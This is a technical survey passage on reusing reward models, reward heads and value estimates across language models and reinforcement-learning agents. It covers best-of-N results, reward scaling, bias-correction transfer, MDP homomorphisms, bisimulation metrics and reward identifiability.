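A reward model that reads text can score any language model's answers without a map between the two models' representations, because it computes its own activations from the text. A reward head that reads the activations of the policy (the language model writing the answers) only works with that model's representations, so a developer needs a map to reuse it on another model, as with a probe. A value estimate predicts how well one particular policy will do, so it can be wrong for another policy even if the map is perfect.

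### Reward models that read text

When a text-reading reward model is used with a new policy, it has to judge different answers. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied six published reward models to answers from three language models. It used best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. The table shows how often the answers picked by two of the reward models were correct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

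| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Skywork, best of 4 | Skywork, best of 64 | Math-Shepherd, best of 4 | Math-Shepherd, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.0% | 77.2% | 85.2% | 54.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4% | 89.6% | 89.2% | 80.6% | 73.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 87.4% | 84.8% | 86.8% |

Math-Shepherd raises Ministral's score by 5 to 7 points. With both Llama models, using it to choose among 64 answers gives worse results than taking a single answer. The Llama models may lay out their reasoning steps differently than the answers in Math-Shepherd's training data do. Unfamiliar questions are an unlikely cause, since its training included GSM8K.

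Average accuracy can easily miss this kind of failure. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. But best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, and a new policy may write more answers that wrongly get the highest scores. Suppose a reward model is always right, except that it gives its top score to wrong answers that include a claim to have been double-checked. If these make up 0.1% of policy A's answers, the reward model's accuracy on random pairs is about 99.8%, and best-of-64 picks a bad answer for about 6% of prompts. If they make up 5% of policy B's answers, best-of-64 picks a bad answer for about 96% of prompts. Accuracy measured on A's answers would not reveal this problem, and accuracy measured on B's answers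 would still be about 90%.

Some reward models are more sensitive to wording than others. Razin and colleagues compared explicit reward models, which have a reward head, with implicit ones, which compute the reward from the probability that a trained language model gives the answer:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. The explicit and implicit reward models started from the same language models and learned from the same preferences. The explicit ones were usually more accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test answers, though the implicit ones did as well or better on maths and code. A new policy that words similar answers differently changes them in much the same way as paraphrasing does, so implicit reward models are probably riskier to reuse.

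Training a policy creates the same mismatch gradually, because its answers change while the reward model stays fixed. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also fed the policy's current hidden states to the reward head through a small attention module, and retrained the module and head at every step. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 5.2 to 8.0 points over the same training with a fixed reward model. Each update treats the answers the reward model scores highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected ones, so it needs no new labels but can't detect when the top-scoring answer is bad. The new head also depends on one policy's activations, so it loses the main advantage of a text-only reward model.

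### Offsets, scales and the strength of optimisation

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Adding a constant to the scores of both answers to a prompt changes neither their ranking nor the predicted preference probabilities, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Multiplying all scores by a positive number k keeps every ranking but changes the probabilities. For example, if k is 5, a gap of 1 between two answers becomes a gap of 5, and the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer rises from 73% to 99.3%.

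Best-of-N depends only on the ranking, so neither change affects it. Training a policy is different. A common objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π_ref, and the policy that maximises it is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Adding a constant to the reward multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Multiplying the reward by k > 1 has the same effect as dividing β by k, so it strengthens the optimisation.

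Reward models can differ widely in the scale of their scores. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared Skywork and ArmoRM, two reward models built on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Their accuracy on a set of diagnostic pairs was similar, at 93.5% for Skywork and 94.2% for ArmoRM. But the average gap between the better and worse answers on helpfulness was 6.4 for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM, whose 19 objectives Nadaf combined into one average direction. With β = 1, a gap of 6.4 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 600, and a gap of 0.08 multiplies them by 1.08. Anyone who swaps one reward model for the other therefore has to reset β. Some training methods avoid this problem by standardising the scores of all the answers to a prompt.

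A reward model that always ranks answers correctly can still make a policy worse if its scale is wrong. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and the KL penalty has coefficient β = 1. The best policy chooses the better answer 73% of the time, for an average reward minus KL penalty of 0.62. A reward model that multiplies the true reward by 5 ranks the answers the same way, but it leads to a policy that chooses the better answer 99.3% of the time and achieves only 0.34, which is lower than the starting model's 0.5.

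*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* uses a measure that captures such losses. The 2025 paper judges a reused reward model by the policy it leads to:

gap = J(best policy for the true reward) − J(best policy for the reused reward)

J is the average true reward minus the KL penalty. In the example, the gap is 0.28. Measuring this gap in practice is much harder than measuring accuracy, because it requires training a policy and then judging the policy's answers with something more reliable than the reused reward model.

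### Carrying a reward head

A linear reward head follows the probe law, so its carried weights are Mᵀw. Because only comparisons between answers to the same prompt matter, the error that counts is

w·e(x, y₁) − w·e(x, y₂)

where e is again the part of the source activation that the map gets wrong. An error shared by all the answers to a prompt is harmless. But a good overall fit can also hide a useless head. Suppose 90% of the variance in reward scores is between prompts and 10% is between answers to the same prompt. A map that reproduces only the differences between prompts predicts the scores with an R² of 0.9, yet the carried head gives every answer to a prompt the same score. A useful test therefore has to compare answers within each prompt.

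Searches of arXiv have found no direct test of using a fitted map to move a reward head from one base model to another. In the closest experiment, Gorbett and Jana generated text through maps fitted on 4,000 examples, using models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Only some pairs of models produced coherent text. A reward head, like a probe, reads only one direction, so it might work where text generation fails.

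A reward head may be harder to transfer than an ordinary probe because training a reward model usually changes the whole network under the head, and an ordinary language model may not encode what that training added. Nadaf applied the reward head to each layer's activations and found that the gap between the scores of better and worse answers reached half its final size about 90% of the way through Skywork's layers and 64–78% of the way through ArmoRM's. Much of the preference therefore appears along the head's direction only late in the network, though earlier layers could encode it along other directions.

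The reward head that Guo and colleagues built, called SWIFT, avoids this obstacle because it reads an unmodified language model. For each token t, it joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and computes a reward rₜ and a gating value from it, both by linear formulas. A sigmoid turns the gating value into a weight gₜ between 0 and 1, and the answer's score is

R = Σ gₜrₜ / Σ gₜ

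If a map adds the same constant to every rₜ or multiplies them all by the same positive number, the ranking of answers doesn't change. Similar errors in the gating values can change it. Suppose one answer has two tokens with rewards 1 and 0 and gating values 2 and −2, so its score is 0.88. Another answer's tokens all have reward 0.8, so its score is 0.8. If the map halves the gating values, the first answer's score falls to 0.73 and the second answer ranks first.

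Developers can use this method on a new language model without mapping the existing head, because training another takes little compute. Guo and colleagues trained a separate head for each language model on 6,000 questions with eight answers each. Each head has only 180,000 to 300,000 parameters. On MATH, a set of harder maths problems, the answers chosen by the heads were correct 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for the best text-reading reward model. A developer could also refit the head on old labelled answers, as with a stale probe, so a mapped head would be useful mainly when those labels are unavailable.

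### Carrying a correction from one reward model to others

Reward models often prefer well-formatted answers even when those answers are wrong. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced this bias without retraining, using sparse autoencoders made for the base model Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 500 answers in two versions, one in plain text and one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. They selected the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Setting these features to zero and rebuilding the activations removes much of the formatting's influence on the score.

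Sun and colleagues found the features in Skywork, suppressed the same ones in five other reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, and used RM-Bench to test the effect. In RM-Bench's Easy comparisons, the correct answer has better formatting; in its Normal ones, both answers have the same formatting; and in its Hard ones, the wrong answer has better formatting. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

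| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Overall, using its own features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | −11.9 | −3.4 | +8.6 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| URM | −11.2 | −1.1 | +14.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Base-RM | −13.1 | −3.2 | +1.3 | −5.0 | −0.7 |
| Instruct-RM | −14.8 | −0.1 | +8.2 | −2.2 | +0.7 |
| Tulu | −37.7 | −10.4 | +28.4 | −6.5 | +1.6 |

A successful correction should lower accuracy somewhat on Easy comparisons, because the reward model can no longer use formatting as a shortcut. URM came close to ignoring formatting, with accuracies of 72.7% on Easy, 72.6% on Normal and 67.9% on Hard comparisons. Tulu scored 54.2% on Easy and 62.3% on Hard, so it now favoured plain answers. It also lost 10.4 points on Normal comparisons, where formatting gives no advantage, so the correction made it less accurate at scoring content. When Sun and colleagues used features found in Tulu itself, the loss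 on Normal comparisons was only 0.2 points.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models share representations of formatting at the level of the architecture. But all six reward models started from the weights of Llama-3.1-8B or its instruction-tuned version, so they also share coordinates. The result is closer to a frozen probe still working after fine-tuning than to a transfer between separately trained models. To correct a reward model built on Gemma, the researchers used separate autoencoders made for Gemma.

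*Patterning in Practice* (2026) transferred a bias correction between base models through training data. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B to calculate how much to weight each training example to reduce bias, then trained other reward models on the reweighted data. Two versions of the method raised accuracy on Hard comparisons by 16.0 and 8.3 points for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 5.7 for SteerRM. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were only 2.8 and 1.9 points, compared with 9.2 for SteerRM. The method doesn't require the models' internal coordinates to match, so a mismatch can't explain the weaker result on Llama. The same examples may teach different base models different biases.

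### Value estimates depend on the policy

Suppose model A solves a certain maths problem in 90% of its attempts and model B in 30%. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the problem's value is 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. Now suppose a perfect map turns B's activation for the problem into A's. Applied to the mapped activation, A's value head returns 0.9, as the probe law implies, which overestimates B's value by 0.6.

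The error makes training noisier when B trains on the problem. Reinforcement learning often subtracts the value from each attempt's reward, so that the model learns from results that are better or worse than expected. With the correct value, a success counts as +0.7 and a failure as −0.3, which average to zero over B's attempts. With A's value, a success counts as only +0.1 and a failure as −0.9, and the average squared signal rises from 0.21 to 0.57. The average direction of learning stays the same, because the same number is subtracted from every attempt at the problem.

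Adjusting the offset or scale doesn't fix this in general. If A solves a second problem 60% of the time and B solves it 80% of the time, the two models rank the problems in opposite orders. Value estimates transfer better when the same tasks are hard for both models. That is probably why, in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, a probe for the questions Llama couldn't answer also predicted many of Qwen's failures.

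In *MASPRM*, Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025) tested a text-reading value estimate on a new policy. In their system, several copies of a language model with different roles exchange messages to solve a problem. MASPRM is a process reward model, so it scores unfinished work. It reads the messages so far and estimates how likely the final answer is to be right. A tree search uses this estimate to select which continuations to explore. Yazdani and colleagues trained MASPRM on attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B agents, then used it unchanged with Llama-3.2-3B agents. They did the same with an outcome reward model, which judges only finished work. The table shows the gain in percentage points over a search guided by the agents' own probabilities.

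| Test | MASPRM, Qwen agents | MASPRM, Llama agents | Outcome model, Qwen agents | Outcome model, Llama agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +20.4 | +11.2 | +5.9 | +3.2 |
| MATH | +9.3 | +8.7 | +3.7 | +3.5 |
| MMLU | +14.7 | +13.0 | +6.6 | +5.8 |
| LogiQA | +9.0 | +8.7 | +4.9 | +4.7 |

MASPRM kept about 55% of its gain on GSM8K and 88–97% on the other tests. The outcome model kept almost the same share as MASPRM on every test. If policy dependence had caused the losses, the outcome model should have kept more of its gain, because whether a finished answer is correct doesn't depend on the policy. The drop on GSM8K therefore probably has another cause, such as the different wording of Llama's messages.

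MASPRM's training may also have helped it transfer. It learned from Bradley–Terry comparisons between alternative next steps from the same point, so a general difference in ability between agents cancels out. The experiment covers only one change of agent, and Yazdani and colleagues did not train a version on Llama's attempts for comparison, so it is unknown how much performance was lost in the transfer.

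The policy also affects what a description of the situation has to contain. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), Qwen-3.5-397B did household tasks in a text-based simulation using summaries designed for GPT-5.6 Luna. Its success was 1.5 points lower with the summaries than with the full history, and the uncertainty interval for the difference was −5.9 to +2.5. Such transfer isn't guaranteed, according to the paper, because a weaker agent may need details that a stronger one can infer.

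Another approach is to give the value model evidence about the new policy. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual V(x) with V(C, x), where x is a prompt and C is a list of 256 other prompts, each marked with whether the policy succeeded. V0 turns the prompts into vectors with a text-embedding model and predicts the policy's result on x from its results in C. Using V0 with another policy requires a new list of that policy's results, but no change to V0's weights.

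Zhang and colleagues trained V0 on successive versions of three language models, saved during reinforcement learning. V0 could lower its error without considering the prompt, just by learning that strong policies usually succeed. To prevent this, the researchers added a Bradley–Terry loss that compares two prompts for the same policy. Any bonus for the policy's general strength cancels in that comparison, so V0 has to learn which prompts are harder for that policy.

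V0 separated likely successes from likely failures with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.71 on prompts it had not seen in training. A conventional value model, which Zhang and colleagues kept updating as the policy changed, reached only 0.51 to 0.56. V0 also correctly predicted which of two versions of a model would do better on the same prompt 80–90% of the time, though much of that accuracy could come from picking the version that was stronger overall.

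V0's predicted success rates had a root-mean-square error of 0.37 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. That may be accurate enough to decide which prompts to give more attempts, but the error is too large to rely on the prediction for a single prompt. V0 also predicts success before the model starts to answer, so it can't replace a process reward model that scores unfinished answers.

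## What must a mapping between states preserve for rewards and values to stay correct?

Two systems that divide the world into different states need a mapping between those states to share a reward or a value estimate. A reward depends on what happens at one moment, so the mapping only has to match states and actions that have the same reward. Because a value also depends on what happens afterward, the mapping must match where each action leads as well.

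### Markov decision processes and homomorphisms

The usual way to state these requirements exactly is with a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(t | s, a) that the next state will be t. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. If γ is the discount factor, the optimal value of an action is

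Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(t | s, a) V*(t)

where the sum runs over all next states t, and V*(t) is the value of the best action in t. V*(s) is therefore the discounted reward that the best policy collects on average from s.

Suppose system A has the known values and system B needs them. A function f assigns each state of B to a state of A, and for each state s of B, a function g_s assigns B's actions to A's. The mapping runs from target to source, as it does for a probe, so the carried value of s is V_A(f(s)). Ravindran and Barto (2004), in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, call such a mapping an MDP homomorphism if it meets two conditions for every state s and action a of B:

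R_A(f(s), g_s(a)) = R_B(s, a)

P_A(u | f(s), g_s(a)) = Σ P_B(t | s, a) for every state u of A

The sum in the second condition runs over the states t that f maps to u. B may have many such states, and only the total probability of reaching one of them has to match. Every state and action of A must also have a counterpart in B. Otherwise A's values could depend on a move that B can't make, such as flying over an obstacle.

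The action mapping can differ from state to state. Ravindran and Barto give the example of a square grid that is symmetric about the diagonal through its goal. Moving east from a cell is equivalent to moving north from its mirror image. A homomorphism can send both cells to one state and both moves to one action, so a smaller grid is enough to solve the problem.

The proof that optimal values carry over works by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the value of an action is just its reward, and the first condition makes the rewards equal. Now suppose the best values with n steps left agree, so that V_B(t) = V_A(f(t)) for every t. With n + 1 steps left, the value of action a in s is

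R_B(s, a) + γ Σ P_B(t | s, a) V_A(f(t)) = R_A(f(s), g_s(a)) + γ Σ P_A(u | f(s), g_s(a)) V_A(u)

The two sides are equal because we can group B's next states by the state of A they map to and apply the second condition to each group. The right side is the value of the matching action in A. Since every action of A has a counterpart in B, the best actions have equal values. As n grows, the values approach V*, so V*_B(s) = V*_A(f(s)).

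*Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) uses the same induction for policies that aren't optimal. The result then holds only if B follows the lifted policy. Under that policy, the total probability of B's actions that map to a given action of A equals the probability that A chooses that action. Two models that solve the same maths problem 90% and 30% of the time don't meet this condition, so the value estimate in the earlier example was wrong.

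### Why matching rewards is not enough

Suppose B has two corridors, x and y, and entering either gives no reward. Corridor x leads to a room that gives a reward of 10, after which the task ends. Corridor y leads to an empty room. A mapping sends both corridors to a single state in A. With a discount of 0.9, the value of x is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the value of y is 0.

The mapping preserves the corridors' rewards, but A has only one value for both corridors, and the correct values are 9 for x and 0 for y. The best compromise, 4.5, is off by 4.5 in both. The second condition rules this mapping out, because the probability of reaching the room that gives the reward is 1 from x and 0 from y, and A's single corridor can't match both.

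The mapping would still be good enough to transfer the reward. B could then compute the values 9 and 0 from that reward and its own knowledge of where the corridors lead. This takes more planning or learning than reusing values already computed, but the two systems' transitions don't have to match.

Less artificial mappings fail in the same way. For the two warehouse robots from earlier, the obvious mapping sends each position in metres to the nearest shelf. Suppose each shelf is three metres long, the first robot moves one shelf per step, and the second moves one metre per step. If acting at the next shelf earns 10, the first robot's value for the current shelf is 9. That value is correct for the second robot in the last metre of the shelf, but from the first metre it needs three steps, so the correct value there is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

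### Weaker conditions

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) notes that a homomorphism reduces to bisimulation when g_s leaves every action unchanged. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. The definition refers to itself, but a simple procedure finds the groups. It starts with all states in one group and splits that group wherever rewards differ. It then splits any group whose members have different probabilities of reaching the other groups, and repeats this step until nothing changes. In the corridor example, the first round separates the room with the reward, and the second separates x from y.

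The procedure takes time proportional to the number of actions times the cube of the number of states. Finding symmetries that also rename actions, as in the grid, is harder. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran proved in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* that it is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels. No known method solves that problem in polynomial time, although existing programs usually solve it quickly.

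Bisimulation preserves more than most uses require. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman ordered the weaker conditions into a hierarchy. Their later paper *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises it. Each condition in the table implies the ones below it. Planning computes the best policy from known rewards and transitions, while Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience.

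| What merged states must share | Planning with merged states | Q-learning with merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The optimal value of every action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but choosing the highest-valued action is optimal |
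| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The corridors show how the condition in the last row can fail. The best action in both is to walk forward, so the condition allows a planner to merge them. We can add a hall with two doors. The left door leads to x and gives no reward, and the right door leads to y and gives an immediate reward of 1. The left door is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the right door is worth 1. After the merger, both doors lead to the same state, so the right door looks better by 1 whatever value that state has, and the planner chooses it and loses 7.1.

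A finished policy would still work after the same merger, because "take the left door, then walk forward" needs only one instruction for both corridors. What a mapping must preserve therefore depends on what it transfers. To transfer a policy, it only has to preserve the best action. To transfer V*, it must also preserve the value of that action, and to transfer a value estimate for an arbitrary policy, it must meet at least the condition in the second row.

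The weaker conditions are also more likely to fail when the environment changes. Suppose one state gives a reward of 9 immediately, another gives a reward of 10 one step later, and both have only one action. With a discount of 0.9, they have the same optimal value, so the third condition allows merging them. If the target uses a discount of 0.5, their values are 9 and 5. Bisimulation would have kept them separate because their immediate rewards differ.

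Walsh and colleagues propose transferring the rule for merging states instead of the values, partly because earlier work found that value functions depend heavily on the size of the problem. Their algorithm solves several small source tasks, finds which variables matter in each, and keeps a variable in the target if it mattered in any source task. They illustrate it with grid worlds whose states record a position (X, Y), a colour and a counter. Preserving the optimal value of every action required X, Y and the colour, while preserving the best action and its value required only X and Y, and preserving just the best action required only X.

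Dropping the colour and counter saves a lot of work in larger tasks, where each can take many values. But planning with X alone gave a suboptimal policy, as the hierarchy allows. Preserving the best action and its value was therefore the coarsest condition still safe for planning. The guarantee assumes many source tasks, and Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that with few of them, or with an unusual target, the algorithm may discard a variable that matters.

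### When the conditions hold only approximately

If one corridor leads to the paying room with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51, bisimulation treats them as simply different, even though their values are almost equal. Estimated probabilities never match exactly, so a strict test would reject nearly every mapping. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance in 2004, in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They defined it within a single MDP. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, developed the version needed for transfer, which compares a state s of B with a state u of A:

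d(s, u) = maxₐ [ |R_B(s, a) − R_A(u, a)| + γ W(P_B(· | s, a), P_A(· | u, a)) ]

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total needed to turn one probability distribution into the other when moving an amount p of probability from state t to state v adds p × d(t, v) to the total. Because W depends on d, d appears on both sides of its definition. One computes d by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

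The two nearly identical corridors have equal rewards, and the optimal plan moves 0.01 of the probability between the room with the reward and the empty one, which are 10 apart. The distance between the corridors is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09, exactly the difference between their values. For the original corridors x and y, all the probability has to move, so the distance is 9.

Tao and colleagues proved that the distance always limits the error in a carried optimal value:

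|V*_B(s) − V*_A(u)| ≤ d(s, u)

The proof is again by induction. The difference between two optimal values is at most the difference in reward plus γ times the average difference in the values of the next states, and the cost of moving the probability is at least as large as that average. The bound also gives a way to choose a mapping by sending each state of B to the closest state of A. Peter de Blanc's 2011 procedure for moving an agent's goals to a new description of the world also searches for the mapping that best matches transitions. Tao and colleagues describe variants for systems with different action sets and for policies that aren't optimal.

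Carrying a policy has a looser guarantee. If every state of B is within D of its counterpart in A, and the policy falls short of the best possible value in A by at most L, then in B it falls short by at most

2D/(1 − γ) + L(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)

With a discount of 0.9, the bound is 20D + 19L. In tests on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, the bound held in every trial, while a similarity measure from earlier work was sometimes smaller than the actual loss.

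Ravindran and Barto give a bound that is easier to compute because it doesn't require the distance. Let K be the largest mismatch in reward, p the largest mismatch in transition probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences over A's states), and δ the range of rewards in A. The optimal policy for A, carried over to B, loses at most

2/(1 − γ) × [K + γδp/(1 − γ)]

The table evaluates this for a reward mismatch of 0.01, a probability mismatch of 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1.

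| Discount | Largest possible loss under the bound | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 992 | 100 |

With a discount of 0.5, the mapping is clearly safe. At 0.9 the bound hardly excludes anything, and at 0.99 it is useless, because no policy can lose more than 100. The bound on the error in the carried values is half as large, which barely changes these conclusions. Small errors in the transitions add up over the many steps of long-term planning.

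These are worst cases, and the actual loss can be zero. Ravindran and Barto point out that an optimal policy depends only on the order of the values, so errors that preserve the order cause no loss. Ferns and colleagues compared their bound with the true error on a grid of 25 cells. They merged cells that were close together, solved the smaller problem, and measured how far its values were from the originals. The bound became looser as the discount rose from 0.1 to 0.9, but it rose and fell with the true error. It may therefore be more useful for comparing two candidate mappings than for guaranteeing the accuracy of one. They also tried a simpler distance that was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but at high discounts it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them.

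Ferns and colleagues later extended the method to infinitely many states, including continuous ones, in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*. Tasks without discounting were harder, because 1 − γ is zero when γ is 1 and can't be divided by. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) derives bounds for total and average rewards. Without discounting, the equation for optimal values can have several solutions, and the bound doesn't cover all of them, so a learning algorithm could settle on one that lies outside it.

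### Why a learned reward can fail under new dynamics

Rewards need less from a mapping than values do, but only if the reward itself is right. Developers often infer it from behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning, and many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified an important family of them in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to the reward for each step from s to t the term

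F(s, t) = γΦ(t) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, the γΦ(t) added at one step cancels the −Φ(t) added at the next, once discounting is taken into account. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total reward changes by this same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the MDP, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best policy is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

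Shaping lowers each V(s) by Φ(s), so two systems can have the same optimal policy but very different value estimates.

A learned reward can fail under new dynamics if it depends on the state and action but not on where the action leads. Suppose a hall has two buttons. Button 1 leads to a kitchen, where the agent gets a reward of 10 and the task ends, and button 2 leads to an empty cellar. Let the discount be 0.9 and the shaping potential Φ be 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for pressing button 1, 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 for acting in the kitchen, and 0 for everything else. In this building, it leads to exactly the same behaviour as the true reward.

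Then an electrician swaps the wires. The true reward now favours button 2, but the learned reward still assigns 9 to button 1, which now leads to the cellar. If the learned reward had assigned 9 to moving from the hall to the kitchen, it would have stayed correct, because shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics as long as the reward depends on the actual next state. But button 1 had always led to the kitchen, so no one could have told from the observed behaviour which of the two rewards was right.

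### Conditions for a transferable reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) proposed learning a reward that depends only on the state. They proved that such a reward leads to the right policy under any dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state and chains of links connect all the states in the original environment. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state.

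The reason is easiest to see when actions have certain outcomes. If two state-only rewards r and r′ differ by shaping, then for every possible step from s to t,

r′(s) − r(s) = γΦ(t) − Φ(s)

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so Φ(t) must be the same for every state t that the agent can reach from s. If links connect all the states, Φ has a single value c everywhere, and r′ is r minus the constant (1 − γ)c. In the building, the kitchen and cellar are linked through the hall, so any state-only reward that fits the behaviour in this way must give the kitchen 10 more than the cellar, both before and after the electrician's visit.

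The links can be missing in ordinary environments. In a game where two players strictly alternate, states on one player's turn always lead to states on the other's, so Φ can have one value on the first player's turns and another on the second's. A stronger limitation is that a state-only reward can't express a preference about actions, such as a penalty for using energy.

The argument also assumes that behaviour determines the reward up to shaping, which requires more than knowing the best action. An agent that always takes the best action reveals nothing about how much worse the others are. An agent that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)) does reveal it, and its reward must satisfy

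r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(t | s, a) V(t)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions. Any function V gives a reward that fits the behaviour, so one environment leaves as many unknown numbers as there are states.

Observing the agent in a second environment with the same reward but different transitions gives another expression for r(s, a). Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state and action, so 20 states and 5 actions give 100 equations for 40 unknowns. If these equations determine the unknowns up to a constant, the reward is also known up to a constant and remains correct in a third environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) found less ambiguity when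 they combined behaviour from several tasks. In the building, watching the agent switch to button 2 after the rewiring would show that it wants the kitchen.

The second environment's transitions have to differ usefully from the first's. If they are the same, the new equations add nothing, and if they are almost the same, small errors in the estimated behaviour can cause large errors in the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* also argues that whether ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. A reward known up to shaping is enough to find the best policy in its original environment, but may not be enough in another.

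### What data can check

Some of these conditions are much easier to test than others.

| Condition | What it protects | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped actions have equal rewards | Carried rewards and values | Compare rewards directly, if the target's true rewards are observable |
| Mapped actions have equal transition probabilities | Carried values | Count where actions lead in both systems; no reward labels needed |
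| Merged states share optimal values or best actions | Carried values or policies | Solve the target, or smaller tasks like it |
| The true reward depends only on the state | Learned rewards under new dynamics | Impossible from behaviour in one environment |
| Links connect all the states | Learned rewards under new dynamics | Record which transitions are possible |
| Two environments differ enough | Rewards learned from both | Estimate both sets of transitions and check the equations |

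Checking transition probabilities precisely takes a lot of data. Estimating a single probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 samples by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. Even an error of 0.05 makes Ravindran and Barto's bound nearly uninformative at a discount of 0.9.

Tao and colleagues give a formula for the number of samples needed to estimate their distance. For two MDPs with 20 states each, rewards that differ by at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, the formula requires about 6 million samples of every action in every state to get within 1 of the true distance, which can be as large as 10. Their derivation bounds the error in one transition probability at a time. With 5 actions, the two MDPs have 4,000 such probabilities, and bounding all the errors at once by the same method would take about three times as many samples. Sharper inequalities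 would reduce these numbers, and real problems are rarely as bad as the worst case, but a formal guarantee is infeasible for most large systems.

Several researchers have looked for less demanding tests. Jong and Stone (2005) objected that comparing one-step models requires the true model of the environment. They proposed ignoring variables that don't affect which action is best, and finding those variables in easy tasks before applying the result to hard ones. This is the last condition in the hierarchy, so it preserves a policy but not a value estimate. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) uses statistical tests to choose between candidate abstractions when data are limited. The method has a finite-sample guarantee, but only under assumptions about the candidates.

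A developer who only needs the finished values can test those directly instead of testing the mapping. For each state s of B, one compares the carried value with what B's own rewards and transitions imply:

V_A(f(s)) and maxₐ [ R_B(s, a) + γ Σ P_B(t | s, a) V_A(f(t)) ]

To test the carried values in B, compare each one with the highest expected sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and γ times the next state's carried value. If the two differ by at most ε in every state, the carried values are within ε/(1 − γ) of the optimal ones. In the corridor example, a carried value of 9 for corridor y fails the test because the next room gives no reward. The test requires B's rewards and enough samples to average over uncertain outcomes, and it must cover states B has not visited. If the robot has only walked down corridor x, its data will be consistent with a value of 9 for both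 corridors.

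## Have value functions and controllers been transferred between reinforcement-learning agents?

Researchers have transferred value functions between agents since the 2000s, but usually as a starting point for more training. Others have transferred controllers, the parts of an agent's network that choose its actions, and these sometimes work in a new agent with no further training. Recent value models for robots don't need a mapping between internal representations because their inputs are camera images and written instructions, which all the robots can supply.

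### Hand-written mappings between tasks

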